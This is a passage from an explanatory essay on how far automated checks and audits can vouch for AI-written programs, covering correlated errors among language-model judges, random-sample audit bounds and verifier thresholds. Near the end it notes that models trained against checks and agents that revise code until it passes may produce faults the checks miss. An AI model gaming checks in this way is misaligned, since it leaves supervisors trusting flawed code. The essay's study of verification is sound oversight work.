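Iyengar's reply accepts the ceiling and proposes a method for spending a fixed budget. The method estimates the error rates from a pilot set of programs with known outcomes, then predicts which models to use and how many programs to draw from each. On CodeContests problems outside the pilot, with the public tests as the check, its choices solved 0.62 percentage points fewer problems than the best choices in hindsight. Always using the strongest model fell 0.94 points short of the best choices, and the difference between this strategy and the method isn't statistically significant. On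 these problems, the method's main benefit to a supervisor is the pilot, which shows how low the ceiling is before anyone pays for thousands of programs.

### Checks that share their mistakes

A second check could catch some of the incorrect programs that Arbiter accepts. If it had the same error rates as the partly trained Arbiter, and its errors were independent of Arbiter's, the two together would accept only about 1.2% of incorrect programs (0.11 × 0.11). If 10% of the programs were correct, requiring both approvals would raise precision from 44% to 84%, but the share of correct programs accepted would fall from 77% to 59%.

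Independence means that a wrong program that passes one check is no more likely than any other wrong program to pass the next. This fails if some wrong programs pass every check. Suppose a tenth of the wrong programs do, and each check accepts about 1% of the others. Each check has a false acceptance rate of about 11%, as before, but together they still accept 10% of wrong programs, and using ten such checks would not lower that rate.

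The combined false acceptance rate of two checks is always the first check's rate multiplied by the rate at which the second check accepts wrong programs that passed the first. Only the second of these rates shows what the second check adds, and published studies rarely report it. The student study gives a hint, because the students' review added less protection once training had selected programs for passing easy tests like the students' own.

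Language models share many of their mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics questions, each judged by eight language models. On average, a judge accepted about half of them. At least six of the eight judges accepted the same wrong answer in a third of cases, compared with about 15% if they had erred independently. Taking a majority of nine judgments instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. But the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter on a set of difficult science questions, so extra votes can help when most judges reject most wrong answers.

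*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no known connection, gave the same wrong answer on over 99% of the questions that both missed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found a question with ten options on which all 37 models chose the same wrong one.

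These percentages probably overstate how often two code reviewers would miss the same bug, because a program can be wrong in many more ways than the answer to a multiple-choice question, which has only a few wrong options and often one tempting one. None of the studies measured this directly, and the closest evidence on code is about solving problems rather than reviewing solutions. Iyengar counted 26 problems, out of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, that none of 175 submitted systems had solved. Faulty tests like those in OpenAI's audit may explain some of these failures.

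### Auditing a random sample

A supervisor can measure precision directly, without estimating p, t and f, by having someone thoroughly examine each program in a random sample of those accepted.

Suppose an audit of 300 accepted programs finds no faults. If 1% of all accepted programs were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 good ones in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A true rate above 1% would make such a clean result even less likely, so the supervisor can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. As a rule of thumb, n audits without a fault give an upper bound of about 3/n:

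| Programs audited | Faults found | 95% upper bound on the share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 2 | 2.1% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The required number of audits doesn't grow with the number of programs, which matters where the amount of code is growing faster than the number of reviewers. But 300 audits would still take 250 hours at 50 minutes per program, the time OpenAI's contractors spent on short pieces of code.

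The audit of Arbiter's diagnoses is a small example of the method. Deng and colleagues randomly sampled 100 diagnoses from each of four divisions of USACO problems. The results imply that Arbiter had accepted about 172 of the 400 programs and that three of those were wrong, which gives an upper bound of about 4.5% on the share of acceptances that are wrong. Applying the precision formula to all of the same model's programs gives an estimate of 4.4%.

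The bound assumes that the auditor catches every wrong program. If the auditor catches only 70% of them, as the students did at first, an audit of 300 programs that finds no errors gives a bound of 1.4% instead of 1%. The correct bound could be even higher, because the audited programs have already passed a check, and an auditor who tends to miss the same errors as that check will catch a smaller share of the wrong programs that remain.

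An audit of accepted programs also can't measure false rejections, so the supervisor needs a separate sample for those. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) used a sample of 100 valid mathematical proofs to set each check's threshold so that, with 90% confidence, it would reject at most 5% of valid proofs. One check asked a model 16 times whether the whole proof was wrong. Its threshold came out so high that it rejected nothing in the test set, which included 58 invalid proofs. Another check took 16 votes on each alleged error separately and rejected 45 of the 58 invalid proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones. A check can meet a limit on false rejections by accepting everything, so the supervisor needs to measure both kinds of error.

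### Assumptions that fail outside contests

These calculations assume that somebody can determine whether each program is correct. Requests for software changes are often too vague for that, as the disputed tests in SWE-bench showed, so the labels used to calculate t and f contain errors.

The formula also uses average rates, while a check's accuracy may vary from task to task. Iyengar used average rates to predict the benefit of nine judgments over one on the science questions. The predicted gain was 10.0 percentage points, but the actual gain was 4.8. Letting the rates vary with the problem nearly removed the error. On SWE-bench Verified, the model's ratings of patches were more lenient on easy problems, and accounting for this cut the average forecasting error from 5.35 points to 2.74. A software team whose work ranges from fixing typos to building new features should expect at least as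 much variation.

Error rates measured last month may also be out of date. Developers train models against checks, and agents revise their code until it passes, so later programs may have faults that the check tends to miss. A clean audit applies only to the set of programs it sampled from, which doesn't include those a new model writes.

Unlike contest programs, the parts of a software system depend on one another. If a system relies on 100 accepted changes all being correct, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong.

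Every wrong submission to a contest problem carries the same fixed penalty, but in software most bugs do little harm and a few do a great deal. C_a is therefore an average that depends mostly on rare, serious bugs, which an audit will probably miss. If one accepted program in 1,000 contains a serious security hole, a random sample of 300 accepted programs has a 74% chance of including none with such a hole.
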